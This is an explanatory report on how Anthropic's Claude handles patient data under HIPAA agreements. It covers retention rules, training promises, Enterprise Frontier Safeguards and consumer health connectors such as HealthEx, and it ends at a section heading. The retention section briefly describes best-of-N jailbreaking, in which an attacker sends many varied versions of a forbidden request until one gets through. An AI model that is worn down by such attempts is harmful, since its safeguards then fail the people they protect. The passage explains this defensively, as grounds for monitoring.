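The nurse attaches the doctor's notes to a chat and asks Claude whether the patient has already tried physiotherapy. The BAA covers the notes, the question and the answer. The insurer must first train the nurse, test how accurately Claude reads such notes, and check that she holds any licence the work requires. Under the Privacy Rule's minimum-necessary standard, she should attach only the pages relevant to the request.

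She then wants to use Anthropic's sample Skill for prior authorization, but the BAA does not cover it. If an owner turned Skills on and she ran this one on the woman's notes, she would be putting PHI outside the agreement. The insurer could instead write its own review steps as instructions in a classic project, since the BAA covers those projects and their chats. The insurer could still test the Skill on invented cases to see whether its method is worth copying.

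To judge the request, the nurse needs Medicare's rules on MRI scans of the lower back. Claude can look them up through the Medicare connector using only the type of scan, the diagnosis and the region. The BAA doesn't cover what Claude sends, but a query that can't identify the patient contains no PHI, so the insurer needs no further agreement. The insurer does need to make sure the query is anonymous, because Claude writes it and has already read the woman's name and date of birth in this chat. The nurse can avoid the problem by looking up the rule in a separate chat and copying it across.

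The notes mention an earlier X-ray, but the doctor did not attach the report. If the insurer has set up a connector to the hospital's record system, Claude can search for the report there. To find the right patient, though, Claude has to send identifying information, such as her name and date of birth, and Anthropic's BAA excludes this step.

The Privacy Rule allows the hospital to share the report with the insurer for payment purposes. But if a software company runs the link on the insurer's behalf, that company is a business associate and the insurer needs a BAA with it. Steinlin confirms that Anthropic leaves customers to work out which of these agreements they need and sign them. Anthropic's BAA appears to apply again once the text of the report arrives in the chat. It would often be simpler for the insurer to get the report through its usual channels and for the nurse to attach it herself.

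The nurse also wants Cowork to summarise forty more requests in a folder on her laptop. The BAA doesn't cover this yet because the insurer hasn't applied the HIPAA configuration. Once the insurer applies it, the BAA will cover Cowork in the desktop app, including tasks she schedules to run on the laptop. It still won't cover skills or connectors. The exclusion for connectors is broader than in chat, because Anthropic marks them as not covered at all and tells staff to keep PHI out of them. If the nurse fetched the X-ray report through a connector in Cowork, the BAA would cover neither the data sent to the connector nor the report it returned.

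The insurer also has to secure the laptop, since Cowork's project memory stays on it until someone deletes it. The insurer can check what Cowork did through the Compliance API, but sessions are readable there for only 30 days, so the insurer is responsible for keeping any longer record.

Claude may propose approving the scan, but the nurse and her employer remain responsible for the decision. They must also tell the woman about it through the insurer's own systems, because the guide bars customers from using Claude to communicate with plan members.

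### Hospitals and insurers that use Claude

Little is public about the data terms under which large health organisations use Claude. Most accounts come from Anthropic or its customers and focus on the benefits.

Banner Health runs 33 hospitals and a health plan with 1.2 million members. It has used Claude to build an internal platform, BannerWise, which is open to more than 55,000 employees, according to Anthropic's *Banner Health battles physician burnout with Claude-powered AI platform*. Its uses include preparing cancer patients' charts. Anthropic says Banner's cancer doctors had been doing a fifth of their documentation between 6 pm and 6 am.

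Those charts are PHI, so HIPAA requires Banner to have a BAA with whichever company supplies Claude, whether that is Anthropic or a cloud provider. Banner says that ethicists and clinical leaders review its AI programme and that it carries out annual audits. These internal controls don't show what the supplier may do with the data.

Other providers reach Claude through a software company. Elation Health, which sells record-keeping and billing software for primary care, has built features on Anthropic's developer platform. Anthropic says Elation's customers include more than 46,000 clinical users who care for 24 million patients. At the University of Texas Medical Branch, heart specialists use Qualified Health's platform, where Anthropic says Claude helps identify patients whose treatment could be improved. Carta Healthcare, also an Anthropic customer, uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, so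 Anthropic's BAA doesn't apply to that service. In arrangements like these, the hospital's BAA is with the software company, which needs its own agreement with Anthropic or the cloud provider.

Some companies have kept PHI away from features that the BAA doesn't cover. According to Steinlin, Insight Health, Tennr and Medallion use Claude Tag, which works inside Slack, only in channels without PHI. They have also turned off direct messages to it.

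The largest reported deal is with Optum, the health services arm of UnitedHealth Group. In July 2026, Optum announced a partnership with Anthropic to use Claude in claims processing and billing (Pennic, 2026, *Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude Across Healthcare Claims and Revenue*). The partnership is part of a $3 billion AI programme for 2026 and 2027. Clinicians can accept, edit or dismiss Claude's suggestions, which matters to Optum because it faces lawsuits alleging that its earlier automated tools led to improper denials of Medicare coverage.

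On data protection, Pennic describes the system as "HIPAA-ready infrastructure" and distinguishes it from consumer software. That description does not specify the contract, the Claude product or how long anyone keeps the data.

The contracts are likely to be complicated because Optum has several roles under HIPAA. It is a covered entity where it runs medical practices and where it operates Change Healthcare, the country's dominant claims clearinghouse. More than 100 health plans use one of the billing platforms that Optum intends to expand with Claude. Optum is normally those plans' business associate when it handles their data, and Anthropic would be Optum's subcontractor if the data reached Anthropic. Claude could then process the records of a plan's members even though the plan has no agreement with Anthropic.

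Several of these uses come close to the clinical work that the standard guide discourages. Optum's system suggests a "next best action" to the team treating a patient, and the Texas platform looks for patients who may need different treatment. *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) reports that Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, put administrative work first at a conference in November. He said that letting AI act for patients on its own would need better information and more safety testing. Large customers may have negotiated terms that allow more than the standard guide does, or may buy Claude through a cloud provider under a different contract. They may also think a clinician's final decision satisfies a rule worded as "should not".

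## Does Anthropic train on, keep or inspect the patient data that organisations send?

Anthropic's contract with organisations bars it from training models on their data unless a customer or its staff trigger an exception. However, Anthropic stores patient data in most HIPAA-ready setups, and its automated systems check that data for misuse.

Training uses text to adjust a model, which may then retain traces of that text. Storage leaves a copy on a server until someone deletes it. In a review, software or a person examines the text for signs of misuse. A company can do any of these without the others, so a hospital can't infer how long its records stay on Anthropic's servers, or who may read them, from a promise not to train on them.

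### The ban on training and its exceptions

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer Content includes what an organisation's users submit and what Claude answers. The ban applies whether or not the organisation has a BAA. Anthropic can change these terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so a change should not affect records that a hospital has already sent.

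The feedback button is the exception most likely to affect a hospital. When someone clicks the thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic first removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs, but this doesn't remove a patient's name from the conversation. The stored conversation excludes raw content from connectors unless someone has copied it into the chat.

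An owner of the Enterprise account can turn ratings off. The HIPAA configuration does this automatically for Claude Code and Cowork on staff members' own computers, but Anthropic lists no such block for ordinary chats, so a hospital should turn ratings off itself. If a nurse did rate an answer about a patient, a BAA like the one Anthropic used in 2024 should still prevent training on that chat, because that BAA restricted Anthropic's use of PHI and overrode conflicting terms.

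Customers can also volunteer data through the Development Partner Program, which lets Anthropic train on an organisation's Claude Code sessions and keep them for up to two years, even if the organisation later leaves. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* limits the programme to sessions that run through the API. PHI shouldn't enter the programme, because the BAA covers Claude Code through the API only when zero data retention (ZDR) is on, and accounts with ZDR cannot join. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* also allow a customer to have a model adapted with its own data, solely for that customer's use.

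Anthropic may also use PHI for purposes beyond answering a customer's questions, though these don't include training a general model for other customers. According to Steinlin, the Implementation Guide lets Anthropic index, store and process a customer's data, including PHI, to tailor Claude to that customer. Spencer adds that Anthropic can use limited customer content, including PHI, for safety controls, debugging and support.

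### What HIPAA adds to the promise

As a business associate, Anthropic may use PHI only as its BAA permits, and the BAA generally can't permit uses that the Privacy Rule forbids the hospital. Training a model that Anthropic sells to everyone would mainly serve Anthropic, and a hospital would probably need its patients' written authorization to allow it. For PHI under a BAA, the no-training promise therefore largely restates an existing legal duty. Breaking it would breach the contract as well as violate HIPAA.

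The promise still has some value for hospitals because it protects material outside HIPAA, such as budgets and software code. It also makes it much harder for a vendor to argue that improving its model counts as "proper management and administration", a purpose for which the 2024 BAA let Anthropic use PHI where necessary.

A hospital can't tell from Claude's answers whether Anthropic has kept its commitments. The BAA gives customers no right to audit Anthropic, but the company's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), part of its standard commercial terms, lets them audit its controls at their own expense. They can normally do this no more than once a year, and both sides must first agree on the details. Most small clinics probably won't pay for an audit, but they can ask for the reports of Anthropic's outside auditors, though a security report may not cover what data went into a model.

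### De-identified data

HIPAA does not restrict de-identified records, but removing the identifiers is itself a use of PHI, so Anthropic needs permission in the BAA to do it.

The standard BAA probably doesn't permit Anthropic to de-identify PHI for its own use. In the 2024 BAA, the clauses on Anthropic's own use of PHI don't mention de-identification. Neither Spencer nor Steinlin reports such a right in the 2026 documents, although neither discusses the question directly. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics "if permitted in your contract with us", and may then keep it for longer. A hospital that wants to rule this out would need to negotiate a BAA that expressly bans it.

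If a hospital de-identifies records before sending them, HIPAA doesn't restrict what Anthropic does with them, but Anthropic's commercial terms do. The terms ban training on Customer Content, and their definition of Customer Content has no exception for anonymous data, so the ban still applies.

### How long Anthropic keeps patient data

Anthropic keeps chats on an Enterprise plan indefinitely unless someone deletes them or an owner sets a time limit. The table gives the usual retention periods for organisations.

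| Data | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Enterprise chats and projects | Indefinitely by default; an owner can set a limit of 30 days or more |
| Chats that a user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| API prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Conversations that a user rates | Up to 5 years |
| Content that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores for flagged content | Up to 7 years |

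Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* says that a chat inside a project follows the project's retention limit, not the limit for chats. If an insurer set a 30-day limit for chats but none for projects, and its nurses reviewed scan requests in a classic project, Anthropic would keep those patients' notes indefinitely. Opening a chat also restarts its retention period, so a chat that staff open every few weeks may never expire.

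Anthropic's documents differ on how long it keeps API data. Its privacy page gives the 30-day period in the table, but its developer documentation says Anthropic does not retain prompts and answers by default, except with its most capable models. A hospital would be safer planning for 30 days.

The BAA that Spencer reviewed leaves retention to Anthropic's standard terms, so a hospital that wants its data kept for less time must change its settings or negotiate. Anthropic promises to delete customer data within 30 days of the contract ending, unless it needs the data to comply with the law, resolve a dispute or combat harmful use.

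### What zero data retention removes

Zero data retention (ZDR) removes the stored copy of prompts and answers, but Anthropic must approve it for each organisation. It is available for much of the API and for Claude Code, but not for chats on an Enterprise plan, so a hospital can't have it for staff conversations in the Claude app.

Even with ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and it may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. If its systems flag a session, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years.

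ZDR also doesn't stop developers from using features that need storage. If a developer at a ZDR customer uploads a patient's file through the Files API, Anthropic's file storage service, the file stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches a set expiry date. A HIPAA-ready API organisation would block that upload. A HIPAA-ready organisation may store more data than a ZDR organisation, but it protects better against this kind of mistake. Anthropic recommends HIPAA-ready API access for organisations that handle PHI and says they don't also need ZDR.

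### Why the most capable models require storage

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a storage requirement for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The name is unrelated to coverage under a BAA. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three generations of Claude Fable, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic added the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. By default, it keeps everything users send to these models, and every answer, for at least 30 days. It then deletes the data automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires longer storage.

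Anthropic wants to store requests long enough to compare them because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each version may look harmless or unimportant by itself. Spying and extortion campaigns can also be spread over many sessions.

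Software does the first review. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when the software flags something. Anthropic records each access in a log that reviewers cannot alter. False alarms are a plausible risk for hospitals, because questions about dangerous germs or poisons are normal in some medical specialties. Anthropic could keep a patient's notes for up to two years because of a mistaken flag.

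The rule changed little for hospitals that use Claude through an Enterprise plan, because Anthropic already stored their chats. With HIPAA enabled, their staff can use Covered Models on patient records in chat. They can also do this in Claude Code and Cowork on their own computers if the organisation has applied the HIPAA configuration and doesn't use ZDR for Claude Code. Developers can use the models through a HIPAA-ready API organisation.

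It most affected customers whose BAA coverage depends on ZDR, including hospitals that signed API agreements before December 2025. They generally can't use Covered Models for PHI under that arrangement. Anthropic lets a ZDR customer turn on 30-day storage for a single workspace, a subdivision of its API account, and use Fable there, but warns that the BAA doesn't cover that workspace. A developer who changed the setting to try the newest model on real patient notes would be sending PHI outside the agreement.

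### Customers' objections and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Storing less data reduces what a thief or a careless employee can expose, but it also removes evidence that could reveal an intruder using a stolen hospital login. Hospitals therefore have reasons to want both short retention periods and good monitoring.

Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the 30-day rule hard to accept. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, amend contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Some industries also restrict who may see certain material, such as drug-safety reports, so customers in those industries wanted their own trained staff to review any alerts. Large banks raised similar concerns. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise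 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, head of a security group whose members include major US banks, as saying they had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced on 1 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. With EFS, a hospital can keep the stored data in its own Amazon, Microsoft or Google account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a moving window of recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. It sends any alert to the hospital, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data.

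The hospital has to opt in separately to its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the hospital for storing and moving the data.

With EFS, unlike ZDR, a copy of the conversations stays in the customer's cloud for Anthropic's software to scan, as The Stack reported. If that copy includes PHI, the hospital has to secure it and needs a BAA with the cloud provider. EFS therefore does not abolish storage, despite the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The same article quotes Anthropic as promising "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", which is also an overstatement.

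Anthropic is right that software can't compare requests over several weeks unless someone stores them, but EFS undermines the case for Anthropic always holding the data itself. In its announcement, Anthropic cited "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but didn't say how much of it the 30-day store had helped to find. EFS may also have a weakness, since alerting the customer is little help if the customer is misusing Claude. That may be one reason Anthropic checks which organisations are eligible.

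The rollout is still at an early stage. In September, Anthropic aimed to make EFS broadly available later in the autumn. When it updated its list of Covered Models in November, EFS was still due to "roll out in phases". The sign-up page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers and doesn't guarantee access to those who apply.

Eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR for their internal business applications until EFS is available to them. Anthropic calls this arrangement temporary and may withdraw it. Real-time safety checks still apply. Anthropic's list of ways to use Covered Models under a BAA doesn't yet include EFS, so a hospital should get written confirmation that its agreement covers EFS before using it with patient records.

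## What happens when a consumer connects medical records to Claude?

When a consumer connects medical records to Claude through HealthEx, HealthEx gets a broad copy of them and Anthropic gets a partial one. HIPAA generally protects neither copy. The consumer can disconnect at any time but has to delete the copies separately.

### The four connections

Anthropic offers its four health connections only to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. All were in beta by 20 January 2026, according to Neowin's *Claude can now read your health data and give you personalized insights* (2026).

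| Connection | What Claude can read | Path of the data |
|---|---|---|
| HealthEx | Medical records from different providers, by category | Providers to HealthEx to Anthropic |
| Function | Counts of normal and abnormal lab results; nutrition plans | Function to Anthropic |
| Apple Health | Fitness data such as movement and sleep | iPhone to Anthropic, through the Claude app |
| Android Health Connect | Similar data, on phones with Android 14 or later | Phone to Anthropic, through the Claude app |

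Other companies have added their own health and fitness connectors. One, athletedata, passes on data from Garmin, WHOOP, Oura, Apple Health and 29 other apps. Anthropic warns in *HealthEx*, its directory entry for the HealthEx connector, that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that they will work as intended or stay the same.

### From the hospital to HealthEx

Suppose the patient with the cholesterol test also sees a heart specialist at another clinic. The hospital has her test result, the specialist has her list of medicines, and she wants Claude to look at both. She starts by turning on the HealthEx connector in Claude.

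Before any medical records are transferred, HealthEx has the identity company CLEAR verify the consumer's identity using biometrics and a government ID. HIT Consultant reports that CLEAR's service is certified to a federal standard. CLEAR and HealthEx then hold her identity details under their own privacy terms and general consumer law. HIPAA probably doesn't apply, because they are checking her identity for a service she chose, not on the hospital's behalf.

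The consumer then logs in to her patient portals. At this step, HIPAA binds the hospital and any company that runs its record system, since that company is the hospital's business associate.

23andMe, a genetic testing company, also receives records through HealthEx. It says HealthEx searches for records automatically through TEFCA, a federal framework that links health record networks. If TEFCA doesn't reach one of a consumer's providers, she can add that provider manually, and another company, Fasten Health, may retrieve the records. Most records arrive within minutes, though some take up to an hour.

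HIPAA still governs how the hospital releases the data. Under HHS guidance, the patient may ask the hospital to send her records unencrypted. The hospital is not responsible if someone intercepts them on the way, though it may want to warn her of the risk the first time she asks. The hospital doesn't need a BAA with an app that only helps her obtain her own records.

Once a consumer's medical record reaches an app she chose herself, HIPAA generally no longer protects that copy. Neither the hospital nor the company that runs its record system is liable for what happens to the copy in the app, unless that company provided the app on the hospital's behalf.

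Federal policy encourages these transfers. The 21st Century Cures Act penalises "information blocking", which includes obstructing patients' access to their electronic records. It also requires standard technical links for moving those records. By February 2026, people had submitted more than 1,600 complaints about information blocking, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*. The think tank warns that patients, who now decide where their records go, may not know which protections apply there.

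### Does HIPAA bind HealthEx or Function?

HealthEx is probably outside HIPAA when it collects records at a patient's request and passes them to Claude, because it is working for the patient. An older HHS paper, *Personal Health Records and the HIPAA Privacy Rule*, explains that the vendor's privacy policy governs record services offered directly to individuals, and that other laws may also apply. Flexpa, which offers similar access through TEFCA, says in its privacy notice that it is not a covered entity.

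23andMe's help page refers to HealthEx's "HIPAA compliance", but this doesn't establish whether HIPAA binds HealthEx, since a company can follow HIPAA's standards without being bound by them. HealthEx does have obligations under TEFCA, which works through contracts between its participants.

HealthEx may be a business associate in other work. In its launch announcement, HealthEx (2026) invited organisations to use its service for their own patients or members. If an insurer hired HealthEx to serve its members, HealthEx would handle their records on the insurer's behalf and would need a BAA. HIPAA would then protect only some of the records HealthEx holds.

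Function's status under HIPAA is less clear. It helps people arrange and interpret lab tests, and the laboratory that runs a test may well be a covered entity. Function would be a covered entity only if it counts as a healthcare provider and bills electronically. It would be a business associate only for work it does on behalf of such a provider or a health plan. Function claims neither role in its description of the Claude connector.

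Whether or not HIPAA applies to these two companies, it doesn't cover Anthropic's copy of the records, because Anthropic is neither a covered entity nor a business associate when a consumer shares her own records. Anthropic calls itself a "data controller" for consumer use, which means it decides how to use the data, within its own policies and the law.

The law firm Epstein Becker Green therefore describes the privacy measures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products as "voluntary and contractual". Federal and state consumer laws still apply.

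### What Claude requests and what Anthropic receives

The patient now asks Claude whether her cholesterol has fallen since she started taking a statin. The HealthEx connector gives Claude separate tools for lab results, medications, vital signs, allergies, immunisations, conditions and care plans, as well as a general search.

According to Kahn, Claude requests only the categories most likely to be relevant. For this question it should need her lab results and medications. If it isn't obvious what is relevant, Claude can ask whether she wants it to look further back in her history.

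This resembles HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, but Anthropic chose this design and HIPAA doesn't require it here. Claude also decides what is relevant separately for each question, so the user can't be sure in advance what it will request.

HealthEx offers a firmer limit, since the user can choose which categories of records Claude may see. However, the categories overlap. If she hides her diagnoses and doctors' notes but shares her medications, an antidepressant on the list could still suggest that she has depression. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that records can also contain details about other people. A doctor's note might mention her mother's breast cancer, though her mother never agreed to share it.

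Anthropic receives whatever HealthEx returns. Anthropic says in its connector terms that it logs both Claude's requests and the responses, so it may hold more of the consumer's record than appears in Claude's answer. If Claude searches the record for a particular symptom, the request could also reveal to HealthEx what the consumer is worried about.

Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to use connected medical records to let the consumer discuss them with Claude, investigate abuse, meet legal obligations and, in aggregated form, improve its services. Anthropic says it does not train models on these records.

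Claude's answer appears in an ordinary chat, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Health keeps health conversations and connected apps separate from a user's other chats. Epstein Becker Green says both companies have "compartmentalized storage", but neither Anthropic's launch announcement nor its consumer health data policy describes a separate space for health.

### How Function and the phone apps differ

Function sends Claude much less than HealthEx does. According to Function Health's *Claude Connector*, Claude receives the number of results inside and outside the normal range, overall and for each area of health, and any nutrition plan the user has created. It never receives individual test values. For example, Function might tell Claude that ten of a user's twelve heart-related results are in range, but it would not send the user's cholesterol level.

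A patient who connected only Function therefore couldn't get an answer to her question about the statin. Anthropic suggested more when it announced that Claude, once connected, could explain test results in plain language.

Even the counts can be sensitive, because Function's categories include sexual health and cancer detection. Claude can also send Function extra context to personalise a nutrition plan.

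With Apple Health and Health Connect, the data comes from the user's phone, and no separate company collects records from hospitals. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health in the US* (2026) lists movement, sleep and activity patterns among the data that iPhone users can share. HIPAA usually didn't protect this information even before the user shared it, because a phone or watch recorded it for its owner rather than for a hospital.

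Health Connect can also store medical records. Google's *Manage connected apps in Health Connect* explains that these records stay on the device, but that apps with permission to read them may make copies.

### Disconnecting is not deleting

Withdrawing Claude's permission only affects what it can read in future. The table shows what each step does for someone who uses HealthEx.

| Action | Effect | What remains |
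|---|---|---|
| Disconnect HealthEx in Claude's settings | Anthropic deletes the access token, so Claude can't fetch more | Existing chats and HealthEx's copy |
| Delete a chat in Claude | The chat leaves her history at once and Anthropic's back-end storage within 30 days | The connection and HealthEx's copy |
| Withdraw consent at HealthEx | HealthEx stops collecting records from her providers | Existing chats and probably the records HealthEx already has |
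| Delete the HealthEx account | Every company she connected loses access through HealthEx | Existing chats and her providers' own records |

To remove as much of her data as possible, she would have to disconnect HealthEx, delete each chat that used her records and delete her HealthEx account. The hospital would still have the original records. If she does nothing at HealthEx, her consent lasts for one year, according to 23andMe. During that time, HealthEx can refresh her records automatically.

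Deleting a chat doesn't always remove everything. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic can keep consumers' flagged or rated chats for years, as it can with organisations' chats, and has similar exceptions for legal duties, disputes and misuse. The page doesn't cover the connector logs, so it is unclear whether Anthropic deletes them on the same schedule as the chat.

Other companies describe the same limits. NiaHealth, which offers a health connector for Claude, tells users that disconnecting may not delete information they have already shared, and that NiaHealth can't delete it from Claude for them. Google's *Delete your data from Health Connect* warns Android users that other apps may still have copies of data they erase from Health Connect.

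Any user can delete a chat, but the legal right to have health data deleted depends on where the user lives. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the consumer health data policy applies to users in states with consumer health data laws. Users elsewhere rely on Anthropic's general privacy policy and the controls in their settings.

### What Claude remembers

Claude's memory stores facts from a user's conversations for use in later ones. Memory is separate from the chats, so a detail that was never saved to memory can still be in an old chat.

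In January, HealthEx said that Claude's memory did not store health data from the integration. On 25 August, Anthropic added a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory", and Claude keeps health out of memory unless the user turns it on. The release note lists no exception for connected records, so Claude may remember details from them when the setting is on.

The default may not catch everything. Anthropic says Claude remembers the people and places in a user's life, and a memory entry about regular visits to a named doctor could suggest an illness. Users can view, edit and delete individual entries.

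Memory is on by default for individual users. Pausing it keeps existing entries, while resetting it permanently deletes them, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. Neither step affects Claude's ability to search past chats, which has its own setting. A patient who doesn't want Claude to bring up her cholesterol result again should therefore delete the chat as well.

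### What patients gain and what worries them

Connecting records can help patients whose care is spread across several providers. HealthEx says it can gather records from more than 50,000 care organisations. A patient can then see medicines from two specialists in one list, follow a test result over several years, or notice a missed vaccination. Michael Downs, an early user quoted in HealthEx's announcement, said the connector helped him arrive informed at follow-up appointments after quadruple bypass surgery. His account is plausible, but it comes from a company promoting its product, and one patient's experience doesn't show how often Claude's answers are right.

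The combined record may also have gaps. HealthEx can miss a provider that hasn't joined TEFCA, records under a former name, or a very recent visit. If a medicine is missing, Claude could overlook a dangerous interaction. Requesting fewer categories protects privacy but adds to this risk, because the missing detail may be in a note Claude didn't read.

Patients can get some of the benefit without sharing their records with Claude. Medicare's app directory lists *HealthEx* as a free web service that shows patients their records in one view and lets them share the records with a doctor through a QR code. They could use it this way and ask Claude only general questions, such as how long statins usually take to work.

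Patients are less willing to use AI for healthcare if it requires access to their personal data or PHI, according to a survey reported in *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI* (Vaidya, 2026). About 89% said that AI responses in healthcare need human oversight. Fewer than a third of US adults were using AI to find a healthcare provider, navigate their insurance or create a diet plan. Unfamiliarity with AI can't fully explain this, since 40% of respondents used it at least once a day in their personal lives.

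The market research firm Ipsos conducted the survey for Wolters Kluwer, which sells medical reference tools to hospitals and has an interest in the subject. The sample included 254 people in the United States, and sampling error alone can reach about six percentage points for a group that size. The reported results also concern AI in healthcare generally, so they don't show how many people would refuse a connection they could limit to certain categories and switch off later.

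Neowin reported that some people were already giving Claude years of health data to build personal dashboards, while others remained sceptical about privacy. In its general privacy FAQ, Anthropic recommends "being thoughtful" about sharing highly sensitive details, such as health records.

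## What does the promise not to train on consumers' health data cover?

Anthropic's promise clearly covers medical records that Claude retrieves through a health connector. It is much less clear whether the promise covers health details that a user types, uploads or reads in Claude's answers. Anthropic's general consumer terms allow training on all of these if the user's training setting is on.

### The wording of the pledge

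When Anthropic announced its health integrations in January, it wrote, "We do not use users' health data to train models." Amol Avasare, a product lead at the company, told Fortune that when people connect records through HealthEx, "their health data is never used for model training."

Neither statement includes exceptions or defines "health data". In the announcement, the promise ends a paragraph about the new integrations, just after the assurances that users must opt in and can disconnect. Anthropic could have meant either only the data that arrives through those integrations or any health information a user gives Claude.

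Reports differ on whether the promise covers only data from connected services or health conversations as well. HLTH (2026), a health industry events company, described it as covering data "connected through HealthEx", and Help Net Security's *Claude connects to more healthcare data under security oversight* also described it as covering data from the integrations. Neowin reported that Anthropic doesn't train on "health-related conversations", which would include symptoms that someone describes to Claude without connecting any data.

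The narrower reading is safer to assume because it fits the paragraph around the promise, and Anthropic's general terms make no exception for conversations about health. But an ordinary subscriber could reasonably read the promise literally. Anthropic could settle the question by adding a definition.

Hospitals and insurers don't depend on this pledge, because their contracts with Anthropic already ban training on their data, with a few exceptions.

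### Why training matters

A model mostly learns general patterns from its training text, but it can also memorise particular passages and repeat them later. The risk is higher for passages that appear many times. If a model had memorised someone's lab report, a stranger might be able to get it to reproduce part of the report.

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that models don't store text like a database and can't look up their training data afterwards. Models can still memorise a passage, since the adjustments made to them during training can preserve it. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, because it trains Claude not to repeat personal data from its training text, even if asked.

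Before training, Anthropic also removes the link between a chat and the user's account, and uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate" sensitive data. Only these tools can remove a name written in the chat itself, and Anthropic doesn't say how much sensitive data they catch, or whether a cholesterol result counts as sensitive.

A model trained on users' conversations is unlikely to repeat a cholesterol figure that a user typed once. Repeating a long medical history that includes a rare diagnosis and the patient's name would do more harm.

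Training is also hard to undo. If a user deletes a chat, Anthropic won't use it to train future models, but the chat remains in any training already under way and in models already trained on it. Anthropic warns that users' rights over training data are limited and that acting on their requests is complex.

On the same page, Anthropic says it encourages users not to process personal data with its products. That advice is hard to reconcile with offering them a feature for connecting their medical records.

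### How Anthropic's consumer terms changed in 2025

Anthropic used to promise in its *Privacy Policy* not to train on a consumer's chat unless the company flagged it for a safety review, the user reported it, or the user opted in.

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic asked everyone on the Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It later moved the deadline for existing users from 28 September to 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. New users choose when they sign up.

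Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly true, because Anthropic did ask users but set the training switch in the pop-up to "On" by default, according to *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (Field). Anyone who accepted the new terms without changing the switch agreed to training.

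A subscriber who connected her records in January 2026 had therefore already made a choice about training, perhaps without thinking about health. The setting covers her chats in general, including those about health. By comparison, OpenAI's *Health privacy policy* lets users decide specifically whether their health conversations may be used to train its models.

The table shows how the rules now apply to consumers' chats.

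| Situation | May Anthropic train on the chat? | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting on | Yes | Up to 5 years in its training systems, without the link to the user |
| Training setting off | No, unless the user rates an answer or Anthropic flags the chat | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it |
| User rates an answer | Yes, even with the setting off | Up to 5 years |
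| Safety systems flag the chat | Yes, for safety purposes, even with the setting off | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
| Incognito chat | No | 30 days by default |

When Anthropic announced the change, it said that users who refused training would keep its "existing 30-day data retention period". The 30 days start only when the user deletes a chat, though the wording can give the impression that chats disappear after a month.

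The longer retention period applies to new chats and to old ones that the user resumes. A patient might have discussed her cholesterol with Claude in early 2025, when Anthropic didn't train on chats by default. If she has since turned training on and adds a question to that chat, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation, including the older messages.

### Ratings and safety reviews

The exception for ratings works much as it does for organisations, and users can easily trigger it by accident. If a patient clicks the thumbs up under an explanation of her test results, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation, even if she has turned off the training setting. Anthropic doesn't combine the rated chat with her other conversations.

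Consumers face the same risk as hospitals of having chats flagged by mistake, for example when they ask about overdoses, self-harm or illegal drugs. Anthropic may use flagged chats to train the models its safety team works with. These include generative models, which produce text, as well as classifiers, which sort it, according to the July 2026 privacy policy as recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Anthropic detaches flagged chats from the user's ID for this training, but may reconnect them to take action against the user.

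The January pledge mentions neither exception. A person who relied on Avasare's word "never" wouldn't expect giving a thumbs up to make her health conversation available for training. Anthropic could argue that the pledge covers only records from connectors, or that "models" means the versions of Claude it offers to the public, but it has not said either.

Incognito chats avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says that Anthropic doesn't train on them and that they don't enter Claude's memory or the user's chat history. The user has to start one outside a project and can't convert an existing chat. Anthropic still keeps the chat for at least 30 days, and doesn't explain what happens if the user rates an answer in it.

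### What the terms say about connected records

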